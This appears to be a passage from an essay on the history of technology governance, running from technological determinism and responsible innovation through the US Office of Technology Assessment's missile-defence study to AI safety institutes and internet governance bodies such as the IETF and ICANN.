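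Allan Dafoe disagreed with the constructivists he met at Cornell and set out his own position in a 2015 article, "On Technological Determinism". Scholars had mostly used the term to dismiss each other's work. Dafoe treated it as a family of claims about how far technology develops independently of human choices and how strongly it shapes society. Winner's argument is a mild version, because people chose to develop the harvester. The historian Thomas Hughes went further, arguing that large systems such as electricity grids gain "momentum", so that people shape them at first but later have to adapt to them. The most extreme claim is that technology follows its own course and remakes society regardless of what people want.

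Dafoe argued that constructivists and determinists can both be right, depending mainly on the scale of the question. A historian who studies the bicycle closely will find choices and accidents everywhere, while one who compares armies across five centuries will find that nearly all adopted guns.

He also proposed a mechanism to explain the large-scale pattern, calling it "military–economic adaptationism". Societies try different technologies and ways of organising themselves. Some of these bring more wealth or military power, and societies without them must adopt them, fall behind or risk defeat. Over time such technologies spread, even if many people dislike them. If two countries start with equal economies and one grows at 2% a year instead of 3% because it rejects a technology, the other's economy will be about twice as large after 70 years.

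Japan's history shows that a government can turn away from a powerful technology for a long time, but only while no nearby power is strong enough to punish it. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who faced little foreign competition, gun-making declined from the early seventeenth century. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a Western-style army and navy.

A theory like this is easy to apply too freely, because any technology that survives can look as if competition selected it. Testing the theory requires a measure of competition that does not depend on which technologies survive. Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for the theory, because most countries that could have built them have not. A defender could reply that many of these countries had a nuclear-armed ally and so felt less pressure, but that would mean alliances and treaties can change what competition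 selects.

Dafoe's later writing on AI depends on this concession. In his handbook chapter, he describes "value erosion", in which competition makes people give up something they care about whenever it conflicts with gaining an advantage. They might cut corners on safety in a race, for example, or sacrifice privacy, equality or sustainability. He warns that in the long run, unregulated competition could pull humanity towards whatever is most adaptive and away from what is good. He thinks global institutions could in principle prevent this, though great power rivalry makes it very hard.

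The chapter touches on the concerns of STS when Dafoe lists "the encoding of politics in machines", which is close to Winner's subject, among the perspectives a theory of AI might include. But he says most items on the list describe effects without explaining what produces them, and he builds his own framework from economics and international relations. That framework directs attention to agreements between states rather than choices inside a laboratory.

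Collingridge had also named competition as an obstacle to control, but for a different reason. He thought competing firms or countries become so committed to one vision of the future that they stop exploring alternatives. Public money for neglected designs might help with that, but it would do little about Dafoe's problem, because a country that found a safer alternative could still lose to one that used the more powerful technology.

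In STS, Dotson (2015) cites Dafoe's 2015 article in a critique of "permissionless innovation", the view that inventors should not need anyone's approval in advance. He groups it with studies of how people come to believe that a technology is unavoidable, but Dafoe made the stronger claim that competition can make some technologies very hard to avoid, whatever people believe.

### Putting social research next to the science

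While these scholars argued about theory, others tried to influence research as it happened. In 1988 James Watson, the first head of the American government's genome project, promised to spend part of its budget on ethics. The share was about 3% at first and later rose to 5%. The money paid for research on the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics, such as discrimination by insurers and employers. These implications became unusually well studied, but most of the work was done alongside laboratory research and had no direct means of changing it.

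In "Real-time technology assessment" (2002), David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed that social scientists work within a research programme from the start. The social scientists would study how society had handled comparable technologies, map what the scientists were working on, and track changes in public attitudes. They would also bring scientists and citizens together to consider where the research might lead, and then check whether any of this had affected the scientists' decisions. Guston later chaired Miles Brundage's doctoral committee.

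Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, gave science and technology studies scholars a chance to put their ideas into practice. A 2003 law required the American nanotechnology programme to consider social concerns, and in 2005 the National Science Foundation funded two centres for this purpose, one of them led by David Guston at Arizona State University. His group called its approach "anticipatory governance". It combined foresight, public engagement and research that brought social and technical work together. For foresight, the group wanted people to rehearse several plausible futures without trying to predict which would happen, much as a fire drill prepares a building's occupants without forecasting a fire.

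From 2003, Erik Fisher tested integration in practice by working inside a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado, where he met researchers regularly to discuss decisions they were making. For each decision, they discussed the problem, the considerations that seemed relevant, the alternatives and the likely outcomes. Fisher did not tell anyone what to choose. He reported that the discussions helped researchers notice options they had missed, and that they made modest changes to their work, including how they handled safety.

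A larger programme followed in 2009, placing ten doctoral students in about twenty laboratories in ten countries. Fisher and his colleagues concluded that such conversations could broaden researchers' thinking without hindering the science. The evidence is limited because the people asking the questions also judged whether they had made a difference, and because the laboratories had volunteered. Scientists mostly changed how they pursued a project, and seldom reconsidered whether to pursue it. The evaluators now at Anthropic also work among the people they study, but their job is to check the company's claims, and any resemblance to Fisher's programme may be a coincidence.

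### The four dimensions of responsible innovation

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten drew much of this work together in "Developing a framework for responsible innovation" (2013). They had helped a British research council decide what to do about a geoengineering project called SPICE. Its scientists wanted to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above the ground. The water was harmless, but the test was a step towards equipment that might spray particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet.

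| Dimension | What it asks of researchers and funders | In the balloon project |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipation** | To explore what might happen, including effects nobody intends | Considering where a successful test might lead |
| **Reflexivity** | To examine their own aims and assumptions | Asking what the test was for, as well as whether it was safe |
| **Inclusion** | To listen to the public and others with a stake in the result | Finding out what citizens and campaigners thought of the project |
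| **Responsiveness** | To change direction when they learn something | Delaying the test until the scientists had done more of this work |

An independent panel reviewed the plan in 2011 and was satisfied that the test was safe and legal, but asked for more work on communication, possible consequences and public views. The funder postponed the test, and in 2012 the project's leader cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for geoengineering and a patent application that raised questions about commercial interests. The review mattered because the panel advised the funder, which could withhold money.

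Few applications of the framework have had that kind of power behind them. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his work, especially his concern with powerful interests. Collingridge wanted affected groups to share power, each with a veto. Most later programmes invite such groups to a discussion, but the main decisions are made elsewhere. The European Union made responsible innovation a theme of its large Horizon 2020 research programme, but Genus and Stirling think the programme still treated almost any innovation as good. Researchers could therefore work on how to introduce a technology responsibly without ever asking whether another would be better.

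Collingridge did not say how to decide who counts as affected or how to give those people real influence. This would be a serious problem for AI, because a general-purpose system may affect nearly everyone, and giving each person a veto would block nearly every such system.

### Responsible innovation reaches AI

Brundage made the most direct attempt to bring this framework into AI governance. In his 2016 chapter "Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation", he treated concern for social effects as part of an AI researcher's job and used responsible innovation to assess what the field was already doing about them. He continued the project in his 2019 dissertation. Because this work comes from one person, it is weak evidence that responsible innovation influenced the wider field.

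The framework also reached AI researchers through public funders. The British research council that had paid for the balloon project adopted its own version in 2013, asking researchers to anticipate, reflect, engage and act. The council also funds much of Britain's computer science, so AI researchers encountered the framework when they applied for grants. In 2023 the British government's research agency put £31 million into a programme called Responsible AI UK. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had drawn inspiration from the history of nuclear philanthropy, so the ideas researchers encountered could depend on their funder.

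The widest test came in 2020, when NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", including possible harms. Brent Hecht and other computer scientists had proposed in 2018 that reviewers demand something similar. GovAI researchers, including Dafoe, published a guide to writing the statements. In a 2021 article, Carina Prunkl, Dafoe and others drew lessons from ethics review boards and from funders that ask applicants about impact. They hoped the statements would help researchers spot problems early, but warned that those writing them had little guidance and few incentives to take the task seriously.

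Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read a sample of the 2020 statements. Authors mentioned effects on bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but they varied greatly in how specific they were and how certain they sounded. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers and compared how willing authors were to discuss harms as well as benefits. They concluded that any such rule needs better incentives, clearer expectations and more openness about how reviewers will use the answers. By then NeurIPS had replaced the separate statement with a checklist.

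These statements probably had less influence because authors wrote them after finishing the research, when few would abandon a paper over what they had just written about it. Fisher had asked his questions while scientists were still choosing materials and methods. A mathematician with a new proof about learning algorithms also had little to say about its social effects, and the conference let such authors state that the question did not apply. Even so, thousands of researchers had to think about the question at least once, which Brundage's chapter alone could not have achieved.

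The vocabulary has spread further than the method. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop in Washington in June 2024. Twelve participants imagined two prosperous versions of 2045 and worked out how society might have got there, a technique called backcasting. They also read case studies on earlier technologies such as electricity, which resembles one part of Guston and Sarewitz's plan. But the participants included senior business leaders, financiers and two former members of Congress, and most already had ties to the organisers. Lempert and colleagues recommended inviting a wider range of people next time and letting them write their own scenarios.

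### The dispute over speculation

Anticipation carries its own risk that people may spend their time on futures that never arrive. In a 2007 article in *NanoEthics*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized what he called speculative ethics, objecting to arguments of the form "if this technology becomes possible, then we must deal with its consequences now". Such arguments start from something that may never happen and lead the reader to treat it as something that will. Nordmann thought this wasted scarce ethical concern on imaginary problems while real ones went unexamined.

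Simple arithmetic supports his argument. If a scenario needs five steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening given the ones before, the whole scenario has about a 3% chance. An ethicist who describes the last step vividly can easily make it seem much more likely. But a 3% chance of a catastrophe may still deserve more attention than a certain inconvenience, so ethicists have reason to state the odds rather than ignore the scenario.

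Rebecca Roache, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, replied in the same journal in 2008. She argued that avoiding unlikely scenarios would leave research without ethical guidance, and that people partly discover what they value by imagining such scenarios. Her reply shows that at least one researcher at the institute was reading and answering critics of speculative ethics a decade before Dafoe's agenda appeared.

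Collingridge's dilemma is another answer to Nordmann, because people who wait until they are certain may no longer be able to change anything. This is a strong reason to look ahead, but it does not justify confidence in any particular forecast. Collingridge distrusted forecasts and recommended keeping options open. Nordmann later took a similar view. Genus and Stirling cite a 2014 article in which he favoured searching for alternative scenarios and technical options over seeking comprehensive knowledge of the future.

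Most early writing on advanced AI was speculative ethics by Nordmann's standard. Some of the issues it discussed have since become practical, such as whether to restrict a model that could carry out serious cyberattacks. Others, including the loss of human control over superintelligence, remain in dispute. Nordmann's complaint about neglected present harms also recurs in criticism of the 2017 Asilomar meeting on AI.

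### Advanced AI in 2025 and after

Researchers are arguing about determinism again now that companies say they are close to building artificial general intelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, explicitly rejected it in "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025). They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products people build with them and from the use of those products across the economy. They expect widespread use to take decades because organisations, laws and habits have to change, and they think this gives society many chances to decide how to use AI.

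This argument is mainly about adoption, so rapid progress in AI models does not by itself refute it. Dafoe's mechanism is a more serious challenge, because if a company or an army gains a large advantage from AI, its rivals may not feel free to take decades to adopt it. AI companies can also use their own models to speed up their research without waiting for hospitals or courts to change. How much society can choose probably depends on how strong the competition is in each case, which is close to Dafoe's 2015 point that both schools can be right under different conditions.

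Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues made an argument closer to Pinch and Bijker's in a 2025 paper, "Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research". They pointed out that researchers use "AGI" to mean different things, and that a shared slogan can hide these disagreements and make a choice about values look purely technical. They recommended more specific and more varied goals, and a larger role for people outside the field in setting them. In the language of the bicycle study, they were trying to prevent closure around a design before most affected groups had been heard. A skeptic in Dafoe's position would ask what happens to a country or company that takes this advice when its competitors do not.

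Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* examines why some warnings about a technology lead to action while others go unheeded. Its example is US senator Bernie Sanders's October 2025 video, "AI could wipe out the working class". Sanders never mentions technological determinism, but his title presents AI as acting on society, much as older determinists described technology. The tomato harvester case suggests another way to put his concern. The California farmworkers who lost their jobs to the machine did not blame it alone, and their lawyers sued the university that had developed it with public money.

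## Technology assessment

The social scientists who worked in nanotechnology laboratories had to hope that researchers or funders would listen to them. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a more powerful audience, the committees of Congress that wrote laws and budgets. Guston and Sarewitz's "real-time technology assessment" took its name from the older practice of technology assessment that OTA carried out.

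### How the office worked

Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut congressman, had promoted technology assessment since 1966. He wanted early warning of the harm that technologies might do, especially to the environment. Business critics called this "technology arrestment". Many of his colleagues cared more about getting advice that didn't come from the president's staff. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees relied on testimony from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money.

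The historian Gregory Kunkle argued in 1995 that this second motive mattered most. His article is in the Office of Technology Assessment's archive, *The OTA Legacy*, which also shows how the plan changed in Congress. A 1970 draft bill would have given members of the public seven of the thirteen seats on the governing board, but the 1972 act gave votes only to legislators.

The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party. A study usually began with a request from a committee chairman, acting on his own behalf or for the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board and the director could also start a study, but an ordinary member of Congress could not. The chairman and the senior minority member made most requests together. The staff then wrote a proposal, and the board decided whether to go ahead.

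For each major study, the staff recruited an advisory panel of experts and people with a stake in the outcome. The panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts, but the staff didn't ask its members to reach a consensus. Peter Blair, an assistant director, reasoned that if one had been possible, Congress probably wouldn't have needed the study. Up to a hundred outsiders might review a draft.

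The board then voted on whether to release the report. Members were supposed to check that the staff had consulted all sides and obtained outside reviews, whether or not they liked the findings. One member voted to release a study of the textile industry and attacked some of its policy options in a press release the next day. The reports set out several policy options and the likely consequences of each, but seldom recommended one.

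A typical study took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000, excluding overheads. By 1995 the office had about 200 staff, two-thirds of them researchers. Of the researchers, 58% had doctorates and about 40% held temporary appointments for particular studies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office's budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, roughly a fourfold increase after inflation. The office produced about 750 publications in all, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings.

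The Office of Technology Assessment largely lost the early-warning role that Daddario had intended for it. Russell Peterson, the second director, drew up his own list of subjects to study, which annoyed the legislators who oversaw him, and he left after about a year. His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, kept the office close to what committees asked for. This earned it respect, but it could no longer do much to warn Congress about problems that no committee chairman had raised.

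### The missile defence study

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles that critics called "Star Wars". The following year, a sceptical OTA paper by the physicist Ashton Carter led the administration to accuse the office of exposing defence secrets. Kunkle writes that the charge did not hold up.

In the law that funded the government for fiscal year 1986, Congress then told the office to do a much larger study of whether the defences were feasible and could survive an attack. The accompanying conference report added the question of whether anyone could write the software.

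The 18-member advisory panel included David Parnas, one of the computer scientists campaigning against the programme, and executives from the aerospace companies Hughes Aircraft and McDonnell Douglas. The chief scientist of the Pentagon's SDI organisation attended as an observer. In January 1987 the staff held one workshop on the software and another on how the Soviet Union might respond.

The missile-defense software would have had to track missiles and warheads through space and assign interceptors to them within minutes. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) concluded that there was a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. The report defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90% of performance, and acknowledged that this threshold was arbitrary.

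Their argument was mainly about testing. Large systems such as the long-distance telephone network became dependable only after years of use and repair. A missile defence would presumably be used in only one war, and nobody could stage a realistic Soviet attack beforehand. If trials are independent, engineers need about 300 in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 1%, and each trial would have to resemble a nuclear war.

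SDI officials replied that the problems were manageable and that the armed forces had deployed other systems without fully testing them, including Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis ship defences. The OTA staff considered Aegis too different from a full missile defence to be a good model. The officials' examples show that governments accept some risk from systems that haven't been fully tested, but not that the risk in this case was small.

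The office delivered a secret version in August 1987 and spent months negotiating with the Pentagon over what it could publish. The public version came out in May 1988 without its last three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat the defences. The office printed the missing chapters' tables of contents and protested that the deletion stifled public debate without keeping anything from the Soviet Union.

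The report gave Congress five options. Congress could follow the Pentagon's plan to deploy defences in phases, deploy whatever was ready as soon as possible, or wait until research showed that the later phases would work. It could also return to the modest research programme that existed before 1983, with or without extra work on defending American missile bases. The report did not assess whether the research belonged in a programme aimed at early deployment, because Congress had not asked for that.

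Newspapers reported the software finding less carefully. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported that the system "likely" would fail catastrophically, but the office had meant only that the probability of such a failure was large enough to take seriously. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* listed the finding among critics' "incorrect assertions". Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted".

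The United States never built the defences Reagan had described, but it is hard to tell how much the study contributed to this, because the programme was also expensive and had other scientific critics, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The study did give legislators a detailed public account of the programme's weaknesses from people who neither managed nor opposed it, which is what Bartlett had asked for in 1963.

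### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 and promised to cut federal spending. *Closing OTA* (Blair, 2013) notes that their plans singled out the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) even though it was by far the smallest agency of its kind. The House narrowly voted to keep a reduced version of the office inside the Congressional Research Service, paid for by cuts to library services and government printing. *OTA victim of politics, budget cuts* (Weingarten) explains that these cuts led some defenders of public access to information to oppose the rescue. The Senate refused to agree to the plan, and OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

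Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, gave the official reason for closing the office, which was that other congressional agencies could do the same work. This is not very convincing, because the Senate appropriations committee found the office and the Congressional Research Service "quite different" in purpose and method. Kunkle, writing before the closure, thought the office had made itself vulnerable to the charge of duplication. It had earned a reputation for neutrality by avoiding controversy, and the more it behaved like an information service, the harder it was to explain why Congress needed both it and the Research Service.

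Robert Walker, a Republican who chaired the House science committee, complained that reports often arrived after Congress had made its decision. This was a fair criticism of studies that took two years, but some stayed useful for much longer than that. The office reissued its 1975 report on oil tanker safety in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

Others blame the missile defence studies. io9's *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science* reports that some people in Washington called the closure "Reagan's Revenge". Many Republicans thought the office leaned towards the Democrats, and Gibbons strengthened that suspicion by leaving to become President Clinton's science adviser. But party resentment cannot be the whole explanation, because Amo Houghton, a Republican on the office's board, led the attempt to save it, and the conservative Henry Hyde supported him.

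Fred Weingarten, who had managed the office's work on information technology, suspected that Congress wanted a "blood sacrifice" to show that it would cut its own budget as well as the president's. He also thought that an office producing neutral analysis makes enemies over time and few friends. As a former employee he was not impartial, but his account explains the timing better than other accounts do. Complaints about bias, delay and duplication went back to the 1970s, but after the 1994 election the new majority needed something to cut, and few members had a strong reason to protect the office.

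### Parliaments, citizens and designers in Europe

The European parliaments that copied the American office adapted it in different ways. France set up an office in 1983 in which members of parliament conduct the studies themselves. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, mainly writes short briefings. The German parliament has used an outside research institute since 1990. These arrangements avoid some of the American office's problems. French legislators, for example, have little reason to complain that a study by other legislators trespasses on their authority, though such a study may have less claim to independence.

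Denmark changed who assessed technology. The American office sometimes consulted the public, and nearly 15,000 people took part in its 1975 study of offshore energy, but its staff wrote the conclusions. Richard Sclove, an American advocate of public participation, argued that this hid the value judgements involved in choosing what to study and which effects to count.

The Danish Board of Technology, founded in the mid-1980s, adapted the consensus conference from American medicine, where panels of doctors and scientists used it to evaluate treatments. The Board replaced the experts on the panel with ordinary citizens. About 14 people spent two weekends learning about a subject and choosing their questions. They then questioned experts at a public conference lasting several days and wrote a report, in which the experts could correct only factual mistakes. After the first conference, on gene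 technology in 1987, the Danish parliament excluded research on genetically modified animals from a national biotechnology programme.

Fourteen volunteers can't represent a country statistically, and their conclusions aren't binding. The method is best at showing what people think once they have had time to learn about a subject, which an opinion poll can't do. The method also depends on politicians being willing to listen. The Danish government ended the board's public funding in 2011, and a private foundation took over its work.

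Constructive technology assessment, a Dutch approach that Arie Rip and Johan Schot did much to develop, tries to influence technologies while they are still being designed. Analysts bring developers together with users, regulators and critics. If Pinch and Bijker were right about how designs reach closure, involving more groups early should produce a different design.

In the Dutch nanotechnology programme of the 2000s, for example, researchers wrote scenarios about devices such as miniature laboratories on a chip and discussed them in workshops with scientists, companies and possible users. A scenario might describe a sensor that worked perfectly but that no hospital would buy. This approach responds to Collingridge's dilemma by letting participants revise their expectations as they learn more. Its main weakness is that the developers still make the final decisions. It is also hard to prove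 that a workshop improved a design, since nobody knows what the product would have been like without it.

### The counterparts in AI

AI governance now has several practices that resemble technology assessment, but their founders mostly named other models.

| Practice | Model or source | Main users of the results | What technology assessment had that it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Algorithmic impact assessments** | Environmental, privacy and human rights assessments | The organisation using the system | Independent authors |
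| **Model evaluations** | Machine-learning benchmarks and security testing | Developers and governments | Study of effects on society |
| **The UK AI Security Institute** | A task force on COVID-19 vaccines | Ministers and developers | A legislature as client |
| **The International AI Safety Report** | The UN's climate panel | Governments | Policy options |

An algorithmic impact assessment is a review of the harm an automated system might do, usually before a public body starts to use it. Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute in New York set out an influential version in 2018. They explicitly drew on environmental impact assessment, which is closely related to technology assessment. American law has required federal agencies to write environmental impact statements since 1970. Canada has required federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment for automated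 decisions since 2020. Officials answer a questionnaire, and the score determines which safeguards apply.

This is much faster than an 18-month study, but the officials who want the system also fill in the form. An OTA panel would have included people likely to object. Jacob Metcalf and colleagues argued in 2021 that assessors partly create the "impacts" they measure by deciding what to count. Sclove had made a similar argument about OTA.

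Model evaluations add direct testing, which technology assessment never had. The 1972 act banned the Office of Technology Assessment from operating laboratories or test facilities, so its staff had to rely on other people's data. AI evaluators can give a model a task, such as breaking into a computer network, and see whether it succeeds. Model evaluation is a different activity that came from computer science, so it is not a reinvention of technology assessment.

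AI evaluators face a milder form of the testing problem in the missile defence study. They can run a model thousands of times, which nobody could do with a nuclear war, but as Alex Mallen described, they still don't know whether the results hold outside the settings tested.

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and several other governments followed. The British institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, grew out of a task force that ministers had modelled on the body that bought COVID-19 vaccines. The American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the government's standards agency. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, came from GovAI and had written her doctorate on the politics of earlier strategic technologies. She brought historical knowledge to the institute, but this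 does not show that anyone there used the literature on technology assessment.

Both institutes work for the executive branch, whereas Kunkle found that the American office was meant to help legislators keep up with the executive. Better advice for ministers can leave legislators even further behind. However, a government department can more easily handle secrets and negotiate access with companies. The British institute also tests some models before release and tells developers about weaknesses in time to fix them. This resembles the Dutch approach in its timing, but it involves only the state and the company, not the users and critics whom Rip and Schot wanted to include.

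The International AI Safety Report has the most in common with an OTA study. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, proposed it in October 2023 and named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as his inspiration. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and 96 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. As at the OTA, the authors keep control of the text, describe disagreements and don't recommend policies. But the report mostly covers the evidence on what AI can do, what might go wrong and how well technical safeguards work, whereas the missile defence study also gave legislators five courses of action and explained what each would involve.

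Ordinary citizens have little part in any of this. During the British AI summit of November 2023, the non-profit Connected by Data brought together 11 members of the public to follow the surrounding events and write recommendations. The method resembled a Danish consensus conference, but no parliament was expecting the panel's report.

Judging by their own statements, the founders borrowed from climate science, environmental law and public health. The charge that they reinvented technology assessment is therefore hard to support, but the charge that they failed to use it is more plausible. The literature was easy to find, and some people in AI governance knew it. Brundage, for example, discussed the Danish and Dutch work in his dissertation before the institutes existed. The literature would have been most useful on policy options and public participation. The pace of AI development partly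 excuses the omission, because a two-year study of a particular AI model would be obsolete on publication. But an analysis of whether to license developers or make them liable for harm would stay current much longer.

### Rebuilding the capacity in Congress

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could revive the office by funding it and appointing a new board. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for this, but the final budget left the money out. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) describes the attempt, led by Bill Foster, a physicist in the House, as one in a series made every couple of years. Others want a new body, and the Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) discusses how to design one and win political support for it.

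Congress has rebuilt some of its capacity for technology assessment inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. The GAO completed its first technology assessment in 2002, on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, and had published 16 by April 2020. In 2019 it created a science and technology team of 49 people, with plans to grow to as many as 140. Its assessments have since covered generative AI, and they often list policy options, so Congress gets some of what the AI institutes leave out. But the GAO lacks the OTA's board of legislators from both parties, which approved each study and gave OTA reports much of their protection against charges of bias.

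In a 2019 review for Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening the GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small office under a science adviser. It did not evaluate reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. Michael McCord, a member of the review panel, told a House committee that Congress had chosen for 25 years not to revive the office, which made him doubt that support for it would last.

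The review also found that the number of congressional committee staff fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. Committee staff had requested OTA studies, read them and used them to prepare questions for witnesses, so a restored office would have fewer staff to write for.

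## Internet governance research

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress, which could turn its advice into law. No legislature has authority over the whole internet, which joins thousands of separately owned networks in nearly every country. Internet governance researchers have studied how people establish working rules for such a system and who gains from them.

### Rough consensus and running code

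The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let these networks exchange data. It has no formal members, and anyone can take part in a working group. In 1992 the computer scientist Dave Clark said that the IETF rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code".

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) considers a working group that must choose between two data formats, A and B. If the chair asks whether everyone is happy with A, several engineers will object. Even more may object to B, so the group looks deadlocked. Resnick advises the chair to ask instead whether anyone can't live with A, and why. An engineer who merely finds B more elegant can usually live with A, but one who has found a case in which A fails has raised a problem that the group must address.

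The group doesn't have to do what the objector wants. It may admit that a design has a flaw and decide that fixing it isn't worth the trouble, perhaps because engineers already have plenty of code for something similar. The chair can declare rough consensus after judging that the group has seriously considered the objection, and the objector can appeal. A hundred people in favour and five against may not be enough if nobody has answered the five people's objections. At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for each option to gauge support without counting votes.

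Resnick wrote this partly because participants had begun to treat hums as votes and to trade concessions. If two engineers each drop a valid objection to the other's proposal, both problems remain in the standard.

"Running code" means that experience with working software counts for more than a design on paper. But a reply to Resnick's draft on the IETF mailing list (2013) pointed out that someone can write a barely usable program and then claim to be right because the other side has none.

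Nobody has to use the finished standard. Companies decide which standards to build into their products, and they mostly choose the ones they expect everybody else to use.

### Lessig's four constraints

Engineers who set a technical standard also determine some of what its users can do. The American law professor Lawrence Lessig built a theory on this idea in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999). He argued that four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning how the physical world or a piece of software is built.

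Copying a song illustrates all four constraints. The copier can be sued for damages under copyright law, and friends who are musicians may disapprove. A cheap subscription makes copying less worthwhile, and copy protection can make it impossible. A government can also work through the other three constraints. In 1998, for example, the US Congress reinforced copy protection by banning most tools for breaking it.

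Architecture works without police or judges, and people may not notice that someone chose it. A court can decide that a teacher who copies a short clip for a lesson has done nothing wrong, but copy protection stops both the teacher and the pirate. Lessig feared that companies and governments would increasingly regulate through software and escape the scrutiny that laws receive.

Sastry and colleagues described chips that would run the riskiest AI training only if several parties agreed. Such chips would be regulation by architecture in Lessig's sense, but the idea need not have come from him, since nuclear weapons had locks of this kind long before he wrote.

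### Who controls the names

To reach a site such as example.org, a computer needs the site's numerical address. If no nearby server has a stored copy, the search starts at one of the internet's root servers, which hold the list of top-level domains such as .org and .uk. The root server gives the location of the .org servers, which give the location of the server that stores the address. Anyone who could delete a country's entry from the root list could eventually make every site under that country's domain unreachable for most of the world.

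Jon Postel, an engineer in California, managed these lists for years, largely on trust. In January 1998 he asked the operators of most of the other root servers to take their copy of the list from his machine instead of the official one, and they did. He reversed the change after an American official objected. ICANN took over the job later that year under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which kept the right to approve changes to the root. Governments can express their views in ICANN's procedures but cannot vote.

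Many governments disliked giving one country final authority, and they argued about it at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. A working group set up by the summit defined internet governance as the development and application of shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. Governments, the private sector and civil society would do this "in their respective roles". The phrase was useful because governments that wanted control could read it as reserving policy for states, while others could read it as recognising companies and engineers.

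The summit left ICANN in place and created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that is open to everyone and can't make binding decisions. The United States gave up its contract with ICANN in October 2016. In 2022, after Russia invaded, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains, and ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the internet working. Countries have good reason to accept a single root as long as the organization that runs it doesn't use it against them.

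### The dispute over multistakeholder governance

Supporters of multistakeholder governance say it lets the people who understand the technology fix it, wherever they work. They argue that open discussion helps these people find mistakes, and that rough consensus protects a lone engineer who is right. They contrast this with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in which governments vote, often in blocs. Western governments feared that the ITU's slow procedures would take away the flexibility that had helped the internet grow.

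Critics reply that although anyone may take part, doing so seriously requires time, good English and often an employer willing to pay for travel, which favours large technology companies. The political scientist Madeline Carr argued in 2015 that the multistakeholder model also reinforced American power by giving legitimacy to arrangements that already suited the United States. Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance in 2013 had made this complaint much easier to believe.

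Vermeer notes that the IETF once refused a US government request to change its protocols so that officials could lawfully intercept communications. This counts against the stronger version of the charge, since the government evidently could not simply give the engineers orders. But the refusal doesn't address the complaint about companies, whose employees write many of the standards.

The dispute came to a vote in Dubai in December 2012, at an ITU conference that was officially about telephone rules. Western governments, joined by Japan and India, lost by 89 votes to 55. Some governments in the majority were authoritarian, but others were from developing countries worried about their sovereignty or their telephone companies. In 2014 Brazil hosted NETmundial, a conference for 800 representatives of governments, companies, civil society and engineers. They produced a 12-page document, but Nye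 reported in *Safeguarding cyberspace* (2014) that many governments still wanted decisions made by UN voting.

### Nye's regime complex

Joseph Nye, an American political scientist and former Pentagon official, thought this quarrel missed most of what was going on. *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities* (Nye, 2014) takes its main concept, the regime complex, from research on other international problems, such as climate change. A regime is a fairly coherent set of principles, norms, rules and procedures for one issue. A regime complex is a loosely connected set of regimes, somewhere between a single treaty and complete fragmentation.

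He compared seven issues on four measures. "Depth" is how well the rules fit together, and "breadth" is how many governments and other actors have accepted them. "Fabric" is tight where states have control and loose where companies and other private actors matter most. "Compliance" is how far people follow the rules.

| Issue | Depth | Breadth | Fabric | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Domain names and standards** | High | High | Loose | High |
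| **Crime** | High | Medium | Mixed | Mixed |
| **War and sabotage** | Medium | Low | Tight | Low |
| **Espionage** | Low | Low | Mixed | Low |
| **Privacy** | Medium | Low | Mixed | Mixed |
| **Control of content** | Low | Low | Loose | Low |
| **Human rights** | Medium | Medium | Loose | Low |

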